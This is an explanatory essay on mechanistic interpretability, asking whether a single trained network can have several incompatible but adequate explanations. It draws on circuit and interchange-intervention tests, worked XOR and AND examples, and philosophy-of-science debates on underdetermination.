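# Can one neural network have several adequate explanations? Underdetermination, relevance and the choice of test distribution

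## What it means to explain a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by an automatic training procedure rather than on rules written by a programmer. Anyone with access to a trained network can read these numbers, but reading them isn't enough to understand how the network arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover a simpler algorithm that people can follow from the numbers, and to locate the parts of the network that carry it out. Researchers in the field commonly write of "the circuit" behind a behaviour, as if there were exactly one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) collected examples of this wording and asked whether the field's own tests justify it.

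### Activations, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that tend to reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

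*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network small enough to write out in full. It takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and its task is logical AND, which means answering true only when both inputs are true. The first hidden neuron computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second; the second hidden neuron computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the two activations, subtracts 1, and answers true if the result is above zero. When both inputs are true, the result is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, so the network answers true. Every other pair of inputs gives a negative result, so it answers false.

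A language model has far too many weights to read this way, so researchers describe it in intermediate terms, such as features. A *feature* is a property of the input, or a variable inside the network, that the network uses according to an explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. In one of these models they found a "quote detector", which is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.

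A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to an explanation, produces a behaviour. The two quote features belong to a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections that closes strings in code. An attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type forward, and the model predicts the matching closing mark. In an *intervention*, researchers set an internal activation to a chosen value and observe what changes. The model still performed the task when Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation, but its performance fell sharply when they froze only the circuit's own nodes.

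In ordinary networks, without this enforced sparsity, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list of candidates. Using this method, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and, close to it, features for Alcatraz Island and the 1906 earthquake.

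The same neurons can be described in different terms. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes two neurons from the string-closing circuit as a detector of double quotes and a detector of single quotes, while Gao and colleagues described them as a quote detector and a quote-type classifier. The two accounts may well agree, because the sum of the double-quote and single-quote signals indicates whether there is a quote, and their difference indicates its type. Any definition of conflict between explanations must therefore not count such pairs as conflicting.

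Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm together with a mapping that specifies where in the network each step takes place. Their example is a vision network that recognizes rectangles, in which some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that there are four right angles. Two explanations are *incompatible* if they address the same behaviour (the explanandum) and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations of different behaviours, or at different levels of detail, do not conflict under this definition. An explanation is *adequate* if it passes the tests that researchers have agreed on for it, and those tests depend on how the researchers arrived at the explanation.

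### Two routes to a mechanistic explanation

The circuit-first approach, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", starts with a search for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. A large network has too many possible parts to test them all, so practical methods usually estimate the effect of individual components and keep the important ones. Gao and colleagues instead used an optimization procedure that deleted nodes to search for the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) first trains a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret, to approximate parts of a language model, and then traces the computation in the replacement. The resulting account applies to the original model only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

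The usual test for a circuit is its *circuit error*. Let $g$ be the function that the full network computes, $S$ the function that the circuit computes on its own, and $X$ the set of test inputs. Then

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the circuit and the network agree on an input and 0 when they do not, so the error is the share of test inputs on which they disagree. An error of zero guarantees agreement only on $X$. Computing the error also requires choosing how to switch off the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues freeze the other nodes at their averages, while Méloux and colleagues remove them, and a circuit that passes under one procedure may fail under the other.

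A circuit that passes still needs an interpretation. Researchers commonly infer a neuron's role from the inputs that activate it most strongly. This work is slow, and Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits. Méloux and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call consistency. Translating one layer's activations into the algorithm's variables and then performing the algorithm's next step must give the same result as letting the network perform its own next step and then translating.

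In the opposite, algorithm-first route ("what-then-where"), the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and then searches the network for activations that behave like its variables. For the small AND network, an obvious candidate stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in a variable $V_2$, and outputs "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The proposed location is the first hidden neuron for $V_1$ and the second for $V_2$. In larger networks a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents Distributed Alignment Search, which locates such variables by the same kind of stepwise optimization that trains networks. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the approach to a working language model, Alpaca, and matches each variable of an algorithm with a set of directions in the model's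 activations.

The test on this route relies on *interchange interventions*, which use two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activation at the proposed location, then runs the network on the base while overwriting that activation with the recorded one. The algorithm undergoes the same swap. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output:

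$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}[A(b,s) = N(b,s)],$$

where $n$ is the number of possible inputs, and $A(b,s)$ and $N(b,s)$ are the outputs of the algorithm and the network on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$. For large networks a random sample of pairs has to stand in for the full sum.

The AND network shows why this test is harder to pass than a comparison of outputs. The network answers all four inputs correctly, yet Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 81.25%. With the base (false, true) and the source (true, false), swapping $V_1$ makes both variables true in the algorithm, so it outputs true. In the network, the same swap combines 0.45 from the source with 0.5 from the base. The sum of 0.95 is below 1, so the network outputs false. Their outputs differ for six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables). A single training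 step on such a mismatch raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs. The networks before and after that step therefore differ internally in a way that only the interventions detect.

How well the test distinguishes between explanations depends on which swaps it includes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines IIA over a probability distribution of interventions that the researcher has to choose. It points out that in the limiting case where base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs.

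Geiger and colleagues argue that an algorithm with a perfect score is a faithful interpretation of the network, meaning that it describes how the network does produce its behaviour, not just how it could. But the score measures the fit of one algorithm at one location, and the formula allows a different algorithm to score just as well. Méloux and colleagues found such cases in small networks trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

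### The explanatory task as a triple

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), revised in 2026 and by a team that overlaps with that of Méloux and colleagues, brings both tests under one scheme. The title recalls an experiment of 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper treats an explanation of a network as a surrogate model, that is, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in its place. Three choices define an explanatory task:

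- the **query distribution** $\mu$, the range and weighting of all the questions that an explanation must answer, including questions about interventions, such as what the network would output with a given neuron forced to 1;
- the **class of admissible explanations** $\mathcal{E}$, for instance all circuits of the network;
- the **error measure** $D$, which puts a number on the distance between the explanation's answer and the true one.

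The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs on which the behaviour occurs and their frequencies, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to the question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. The formula gives the average distance between the explanation's answer and the true answer when questions are drawn according to $\mu$. Familiar methods fill the three slots differently. A probe, in the table below, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.

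| Method | Admissible explanations $\mathcal{E}$ | Questions in $\mu$ | Error $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Linear maps from activations to a label | Which label goes with these activations? | Classification loss |
| Circuit discovery | Parts of the network | What is the output with everything outside the circuit switched off? | Distance between output distributions |
| Algorithm-first alignment | Matches between an algorithm's variables and sets of activations | What is the output after an interchange intervention? | 0 if the outputs agree, 1 if not |

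If $\mu$ gives every interchange intervention the same weight, the expected error in the last row is exactly 1 − IIA.

A task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences agreed in advance not to matter, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, they form an *equivalence class*, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole class instead of one arbitrary member. Even when a task is identifiable, its best explanation may fit badly because $\mathcal{E}$ contains nothing better. Sampling more questions from $\mu$ will not break a tie, because the tied explanations have equal expected error under $\mu$.

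The paper works through a minimal case in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits: neither node, A alone, B alone, or both, with any node outside the circuit set to 0. If $\mu$ includes only questions about the output on each input, then A alone, B alone and the pair all have an expected error of zero, while the empty circuit always outputs 0 and has an expected error of $p$. A researcher who reports A as the mechanism contradicts one who reports B, but both would be right if they claimed only that their node is enough to produce the behaviour. If $\mu$ also includes questions about interventions on the two nodes, only the pair has an expected error of zero.

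This is a case of *overdetermination*, because the network contains several pathways that would each suffice. Overdetermination is mainly a problem for methods that intervene on the network. The paper distinguishes it from *underspecification*, in which there is too little evidence to choose among explanations. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict, and it arises, for example, when researchers have only inputs and outputs, or when they fit a probe to activations without intervening on them.

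### Many networks for the same data

In machine learning, "underspecification" more often refers to networks than to explanations of them. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, can have nearly equal test scores but behave differently on unusual inputs. The training data and the test score therefore do not determine which network results. More generally, for many data sets, a large number of different models reach about the same lowest error. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

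*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three aspects of the effect: how many near-optimal models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different input features. The third aspect is a difference between separate models, each of which may have a clear explanation of its own. The similar problem of rival explanations arises after training, when a single network with one set of weights has several explanations.

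A surrogate model fits the network much as the network fits its data, and many surrogates may fit equally well. But the evidence is far richer, because a researcher with the weights can run any input and set any activation to any value, which is possible in hardly any other science. One might reasonably expect this access to leave only one adequate explanation. The first of two questions is whether it does, or whether several incompatible explanations of one behaviour can all be adequate.

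The second question is what determines which features need explaining. The network's weights do not settle this, so someone has to make a *relevance judgment*, a decision about which behaviours, inputs and features matter enough to explain. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, no choice of $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ is correct independently of the purpose of the research, and the scheme lets researchers choose a task on which a favoured explanation wins, provided they state that choice openly.

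## Underdetermination in science and what carries over to networks

In philosophy of science, *underdetermination* means that the available evidence is not enough to choose between rival theories or explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example. Suppose we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can rule out six oranges, which would cost $12, but we can't tell whether she bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

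The term "underdetermination" covers two problems. *Holist* underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and the evidence does not show which belief to give up. *Contrastive* underdetermination arises when the same evidence supports more than one theory.

### Testing hypotheses in bundles

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, they also need assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and other laws. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false.

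In a well-known case from astronomy, Newton's theory of gravitation, together with the assumption that there were seven planets, gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit the predictions either, so astronomers again posited an extra planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. This time the repair failed, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity. The failed predictions alone were not enough to show that the list of planets was wrong in the case of Uranus and the theory was wrong in the case of Mercury.

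The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. In 1951 he described a person's beliefs, including those about logic and mathematics, as a web that touches experience only at its edges. He argued that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by making enough changes elsewhere in the web. Larry Laudan objected that this shows only what people can do, and that nobody has shown that it is reasonable to keep any belief whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection incomplete, because Quine held that the principles of good reasoning are themselves part of the web and open to revision.

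Some sociologists of science go further and infer that social or political interests must settle what evidence leaves open. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls this the "gap argument" and rejects its premise that evidence always leaves a gap. He adds that even if a gap existed, showing what fills it would require separate evidence.

Tests of networks involve bundles too. In the small AND network of Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm that stores both inputs failed some of the swaps with one variable in each hidden neuron. These failures count against the algorithm and the location together. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activations of the two neurons. A little algebra recovers the two inputs from them:

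$$x_1 = \frac{0.5\,h_1 - 0.05\,h_2}{0.2225}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{0.45\,h_2 - 0.05\,h_1}{0.2225}.$$

Now suppose a researcher places the algorithm's variables in these two combinations and swaps one while holding the other fixed. The network and the algorithm then agree on all 32 swaps. The same algorithm therefore fails at one location and passes at another in the same network.

### Rival theories with the same evidence

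Curve fitting is the usual illustration of contrastive underdetermination. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many but leaves infinitely many others. Scientists rarely choose among arbitrary curves, however, so the philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a case from physics in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the universe is at absolute rest. A rival theory keeps all his laws but holds that the universe is moving at some constant velocity $v$. This adds $vt$ to the position of every body at time $t$, but doesn't change the distances between bodies or their accelerations. Newton's laws relate forces to distances and accelerations, so both theories predict the same observations.

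No measurement could decide between these two theories, so the underdetermination is permanent. Underdetermination is often only temporary, or *transient*. For instance, a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground may arise because the games make children aggressive, because aggressive children seek out the games, or because bullying leads to both. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations, but an experiment that assigned games to children at random could distinguish between them.

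Permanent cases are the basis for a general argument against believing that scientific theories are true:

1. Every theory has a rival that contradicts it but has exactly the same observable consequences.
2. Theories with the same observable consequences receive equal support from all possible evidence.
3. Nobody is justified in believing a theory if an incompatible rival has equal support.
4. Therefore no possible evidence justifies the belief that a theory is true.

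The conclusion leaves room for the weaker belief that a theory is *empirically adequate*, which is van Fraassen's term for a theory whose claims about observable phenomena are all true. According to his *constructive empiricism*, science aims at empirically adequate theories and does not need true ones. A physicist can then use Newton's mechanics without any opinion about absolute rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen does not derive this view from the argument above, though many readers assume he does. He argues that the least scientists must believe to take full advantage of a theory is that it is empirically adequate. Critics reply that this belief also goes beyond the evidence, since it covers observations that nobody has made yet. Van Fraassen accepts that risk, which he considers smaller than the risk of believing the whole theory.

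### Whether the rivals exist and have equal support

In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the claims that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival and that equivalent rivals are equally well supported. New instruments change what scientists can observe, and the background assumptions used to derive predictions also change. Two theories that are empirically equivalent today may therefore make different testable predictions later. Defenders of the underdetermination argument answer that a theory only needs to have some equivalent rival at any given time, and that the rival can change.

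Theories with the same observable consequences need not be equally supported, because, as Laudan and Leplin pointed out, evidence for a theory is not the same thing as its observable consequences. For example, the hypothesis that regular reading of scripture brings on puberty in boys implies that a certain boy who reads scripture will reach puberty. If he does, this is no evidence for the hypothesis, because every competing view implies the same. Conversely, one black crow supports the prediction that the next crow will be black, although neither statement implies the other. A theory can also gain support by following from a more general theory that has evidence of its own.

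Norton traces the premise of equal support to a crude account of confirmation, on which evidence supports equally every theory that implies it. On that account, fossils would support a creation of the world in 4004 BC, fossils included, just as well as they support standard geology. Most accounts of confirmation add further conditions, such as simplicity. However, they do not guarantee that evidence will always decide. In the Bayesian account, which treats support as a matter of probability, two theories $T_1$ and $T_2$ that give the evidence $E$ the same probability satisfy

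$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid E)}{P(T_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}.$$

The evidence leaves the ratio of the two theories' probabilities unchanged. Any reason to prefer one of them must already be in the prior probabilities, so those priors would have to reflect the connections to other theories that Laudan and Leplin emphasize.

### Notational variants

Another reply is that the supposed rivals are one theory in two notations, and so do not contradict each other. Norton argues that this is a serious possibility whenever a short argument can prove two theories empirically equivalent. Nobody can list all the observations that a physical theory implies, so a short proof has to work through the two theoretical structures, which must then be similar. If each structure converts into the other without loss, the theories are probably variants of one theory. If one has extra structure, that structure contributes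 nothing to the predictions and may correspond to nothing in the world.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, find this reasoning in Einstein's work. When a magnet and a conductor move relative to each other, a current flows in the conductor. The electrodynamics of 1905 explained the current by an electric field if the magnet was moving, and by an electromotive force without any such field if the conductor was moving. The current was the same in both cases. Einstein concluded that the two accounts describe one situation, because there is no fact about which object is really moving. Frost-Arnold and Magnus point out that this step requires denying that absolute motion exists, which goes well beyond translating a theory from French into German. They offer no rule for when to take the step, but they say it is a mistake if future instruments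 could detect the disputed thing, and unwise if belief in that thing helps scientists develop the theory.

Classical mechanics is a good test case, because two of its formulations look different yet predict the same motions. Lagrangian mechanics describes a system by positions $q$ and velocities $\dot q$, and derives the motion from a function $L$, usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Hamiltonian mechanics uses positions and momenta $p$, with a function $H$ that is usually the total energy. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$,

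$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2.$$

The Lagrangian gives one equation, $m\ddot q = -kq$. The Hamiltonian gives two, $\dot q = p/m$ and $\dot p = -kq$, which combine into the same equation. The formula $p = \partial L/\partial \dot q$ converts velocity to momentum. Here it means $p = m\dot q$, so dividing by $m$ converts momentum back to velocity. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) gives the general condition for such a conversion, which is called hyperregularity. Roughly, velocities and momenta must correspond one to one.

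Even with this rule, philosophers disagree about whether the two formulations are one theory or two. North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, notes that they are usually treated as notational variants, but argues that their mathematical and metaphysical differences may be large enough to make them distinct theories. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, argues that their underlying geometrical structures do not match and that the Lagrangian one fits classical systems better. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala describe a third position, on which the two are equivalent in a precise mathematical sense for hyperregular systems. *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics* reports Barrett's (2019) view that the answer depends on how one defines the structure of each theory. If so, a complete translation between two descriptions cannot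 settle whether they are the same theory without a view about which parts of a description are meant to represent something.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford agrees that nobody has shown every theory to have an empirically equivalent rival, though there are general recipes for producing rivals. André Kukla, for example, takes any theory $T$ and forms the claim that $T$ is false but all its observable consequences are true. Stanford replies that such rivals only repeat Descartes's worry about a demon who deceives us about everything, which is no more a problem for science than for any other belief. Rivals like van Fraassen's add an untestable claim, such as a velocity for the whole universe, to an existing theory, and scientists can leave that claim out.

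Stanford's own argument requires only temporary underdetermination that keeps recurring, not permanent equivalence. When Aristotelian mechanics was dominant, the evidence of the day also supported the Cartesian mechanics that later replaced it, but nobody had thought of that theory yet. The same happened again with Newton's mechanics and with its successors. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have alternatives, equally well supported by present evidence, that nobody has conceived. He concedes that history can only make this likely. Philip Kitcher, like many philosophers, wants to see an actual rival before giving up a belief. Stanford's argument implies that failing to think of a second explanation for a network is weak evidence that none exists.

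### Different questions and rival answers

Several explanations of one system can also coexist without conflict. Sandra Mitchell, Angela Potochnik, Stephen Kellert and other philosophers have defended versions of *explanatory pluralism*, the view that scientific understanding often needs several models that divide up a system in different ways, each suited to a different aim. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a basic event when explaining a reflex, and then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels.

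*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to networks and criticizes the search for the "One True Decomposition". Sparse autoencoders, for example, produce longer or shorter lists of features depending on the experimenter's settings, and a broad feature in one list may appear as several narrow ones in another. Researchers often regard this variation as a defect. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each list by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

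Pluralism accounts well for differences in level of detail, but incompatible explanations are harder to account for, because by definition they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way. Van Fraassen's account of why-questions can help show when two people are asking different questions. In the network with two copying nodes, A and B, "Is A enough?" and "Is B enough?" are different questions. But if two researchers both ask which nodes the network uses and give different answers, pointing out that science has many aims doesn't help.

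### What full access changes

In van Fraassen's example, no measurement can reveal the velocity of the universe. Nothing in a network is hidden in this way from a researcher who has the weights. So when two people with full access to a network give incompatible explanations of it, it is unclear what they disagree about.

Perhaps the two explanations are only different descriptions of the same facts. Both people accept the same weights, and both can find out what the network does under any intervention by running it. No future instrument will reveal a further fact, so the first of Frost-Arnold and Magnus's two considerations gives no reason to treat the explanations as real rivals. Quine took a similar view of translation. He imagined two linguists whose manuals for an unknown language fit the speakers' behaviour equally well but translate some sentences differently. He held that the problem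 is "not one of hidden facts" and that neither manual is the one correct translation. The two accounts of the string-closing circuit fit this view well, because sums and differences convert one into the other, much as $p = m\dot q$ does for the spring.

According to *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a constructive empiricist would treat a sparse autoencoder as a tool for prediction and control, without claiming that its features are the model's real concepts. In physics, this caution applies to things that nobody can observe. With full access to a network, we can observe every activation, so if an explanation is correct about all of them under every intervention, there is nothing unobserved left for it to be wrong about.

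Researchers can run any given test on a network, but they can't run every test. Switching 300 neurons on and off in every combination would take $2^{300}$ runs, or about $10^{90}$, for a single input. Every study of a large network therefore relies on a small sample of the possible tests, and two explanations that agree on that sample may disagree on other tests. This is ordinary temporary underdetermination, which more tests can reduce. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established.

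Access to activations does not supply the concepts for describing them either. Rerunning a prompt with one activation changed shows what the output would have been. To find out what would have happened if only the sentiment had been different, a researcher must know which change in the activations alters sentiment and leaves the topic alone. Joshi and colleagues point out that data in which the two always vary together cannot provide this knowledge. They give a mathematical example of the same difficulty. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $r$, which turns data $x$ into a list of features, and a decoder $q$, which turns the features back into data. Its reconstruction error is $\lVert x - q(r(x))\rVert^2$. Let $m$ be any reversible remixing of the features. Then

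$$q\big(m(m^{-1}(r(x)))\big) = q(r(x)),$$

so an autoencoder with remixed features has exactly the same error. A preference for sparse features excludes many remixings, but it does not guarantee that only one list remains. More data of the same kind will not help if the error is the only criterion, whereas pairs of inputs that differ in one concept may.

The notational-variant reply is also weaker for networks than for physics. Norton's argument assumes that a proof that two theories are observationally equivalent has to rely on their theoretical structure, because nobody can list all the observations. For a network as small as the AND network, a computer can list them all. Two explanations of such a network can both fit every observation without sharing any structure, so the fact that both fit is no reason to suspect that they are the same explanation in different notation.

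If two explanations pass every possible test, the dispute between them is about what it means for a network to run an algorithm. The two explanations may place different algorithms in different sets of neurons, and each then predicts the results of swaps in its own set. Both sets of predictions can be correct for the same network, in which case the explanations contradict each other only because each also claims that its algorithm is the one the network runs. If this claim means more than the results of interventions, even full access to the network cannot settle it, and the underdetermination is permanent. If it means nothing more, researchers can drop it, as physicists dropped absolute rest, and report each algorithm together with the neurons where it passes the tests.

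Frost-Arnold and Magnus's second consideration is a reason not to drop the claim too quickly. Believing that a network runs one particular algorithm might, for example, help researchers make testable predictions about how it will respond to further training. But researchers have to choose whether to keep the claim only if incompatible explanations survive every test. They can check whether this happens in networks small enough for a computer to run all the tests, because a shortage of evidence cannot be the reason any rival explanations remain.

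## Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out how many explanations of a network pass when researchers can check every candidate. They chose a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which learned XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs have only four possible combinations, and the network has few enough parts for a computer to test every subset of them.

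### Circuits, interpretations and mappings

The network has 18 connections: six from the inputs to the first hidden layer, nine between the hidden layers, and three to the output. Each connection can be kept or removed, which gives $2^{18}$ = 262,144 combinations. Méloux and colleagues ran the candidate circuits as standalone networks and found 85 with a circuit error of zero.

They then worked out what each circuit could be computing, treating every neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. A neuron's activation is a real number, so this requires a cut-off above which it counts as 1, and the choice of cut-off can change the gate. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. An interpretation passed the logic-gate form of the consistency test if, on every input, each gate turned the 0s and 1s of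 the neurons before it into the 0 or 1 of its own neuron. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 passing interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

For the algorithm-first route, Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where the algorithms' variables could be. They counted a mapping only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% and it was minimal, meaning that it had no unnecessary parts. They found 159 such mappings across the two algorithms.

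Méloux and colleagues conclude that identifiability fails at every stage. Several circuits reproduce the network's behaviour, a single circuit has several interpretations, several algorithms fit the network, and a single algorithm can be mapped onto several parts of it.

### Two formulas for the same neurons

A blog post from 2025, *Paper Spotlight*, shows what a conflict between two of these explanations looks like. It uses a simpler XOR network, with a single hidden layer of three neurons and weights that the post's author set by hand. Every neuron outputs almost exactly 1 if its weighted sum is above a threshold and almost exactly 0 if it is below:

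$$h_1 = [x_1 > \tfrac12], \quad h_2 = [x_2 > \tfrac12], \quad h_3 = [x_1 + x_2 > \tfrac32], \quad y = [h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 > \tfrac12].$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. The first two hidden neurons copy the inputs, and the third computes AND.

One interpretation defines the variables $a_1 = h_1 - h_3$, which is 1 if only the first input is true, and $a_2 = h_2 - h_3$, which is 1 if only the second is. The output neuron is then an OR gate:

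$$\text{XOR} = (x_1 \text{ and not } x_2) \text{ or } (x_2 \text{ and not } x_1).$$

The other interpretation defines $b_1 = 1 - h_3$, which is 1 unless both inputs are true, and $b_2 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, which is 1 if at least one is. The output neuron is now an AND gate:

$$\text{XOR} = \text{not } (x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_1 \text{ or } x_2).$$

| Inputs | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $a_1, a_2$ | $b_1, b_2$ | Output |
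|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

These explanations describe different algorithms, unlike the two accounts of the string-closing circuit, which describe one algorithm in two notations. The variables $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same values on input (0, 0) as on input (1, 1), but $b_1$ and $b_2$ have different values on the two inputs, so no formula can compute $b_1$ and $b_2$ from $a_1$ and $a_2$. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) similarly show that no formula can compute $a_1$ and $a_2$ from $b_1$ and $b_2$.

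Interchange interventions don't separate the two formulas either. The output depends only on the sum $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$, which equals both $a_1 + a_2$ and $b_1 + b_2 - 1$. If a researcher replaces $a_1$ with its value on another input and holds $a_2$ fixed, the network outputs 1 exactly when at least one of the two is 1, as the first formula predicts. If she does the same with $b_1$ and $b_2$, the network outputs 1 exactly when both are 1, as the second formula predicts. Each formula therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with its own variables.

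She could also set the three hidden neurons directly, in all eight combinations of 0 and 1. Some combinations put a variable outside its range. For instance, $b_2$ is 2 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 and $h_3$ is 0. But if values above 1 count as 1 and values below 0 count as 0, both formulas predict the network's output for all eight combinations.

*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective and depends on which features a person finds more useful. The example supports the weaker conclusion that both formulas are true of the same three neurons, which anyone can check, and that none of these tests gives a reason to call only one of them the mechanism.

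### Larger networks and other tasks

The number of explanations grows quickly with the width of the hidden layers. As Méloux and colleagues widened them, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also trained small networks on logic functions, also found that wider layers led to significantly more circuits with the same behaviour. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness.

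Méloux and colleagues varied the number of tasks, the noise and the length of training, and report that the problem of multiple explanations persisted under all of these changes. Harder training might have been expected to leave less room for alternatives. A single logic function is an unusually easy task for a network, and one that has to learn several functions at once has less spare capacity. Noise during training should also penalize solutions that work only for exact values.

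Besides networks that compute logic functions, Méloux and colleagues studied one that classifies digits. In one part of it alone, they found 3,209 circuits that passed.

Most of these numbers are lower bounds, except for the 85 circuits, since the search covered every circuit in that network. The count of 159 mappings covers two algorithms, and testing a third could only increase it. The count of interpretations includes only those built from logic gates. In the larger networks, a sparsity cut-off of 0.3 excluded denser circuits from the search. The figure of 3,209 also leaves out the rest of the digit classifier and the different interpretations each circuit may have.

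### Which of these explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they differ in algorithm or location. Nearly every pair on their lists therefore counts as incompatible, including some pairs that hardly disagree about anything. So a lower bound on the number of explanations that pass doesn't tell us how many contradict each other.

For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. These use only six different sets of cut-offs, so each set comes with four choices of gates on average. The first two interpretations on the list differ only in what a gate would output for a pair of values that never reaches it. Likewise, in the hand-built network, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are never both 1. OR and XOR differ only in that case, so "at least one of $a_1$ and $a_2$" and "exactly one of $a_1$ and $a_2$" both pass the consistency test.

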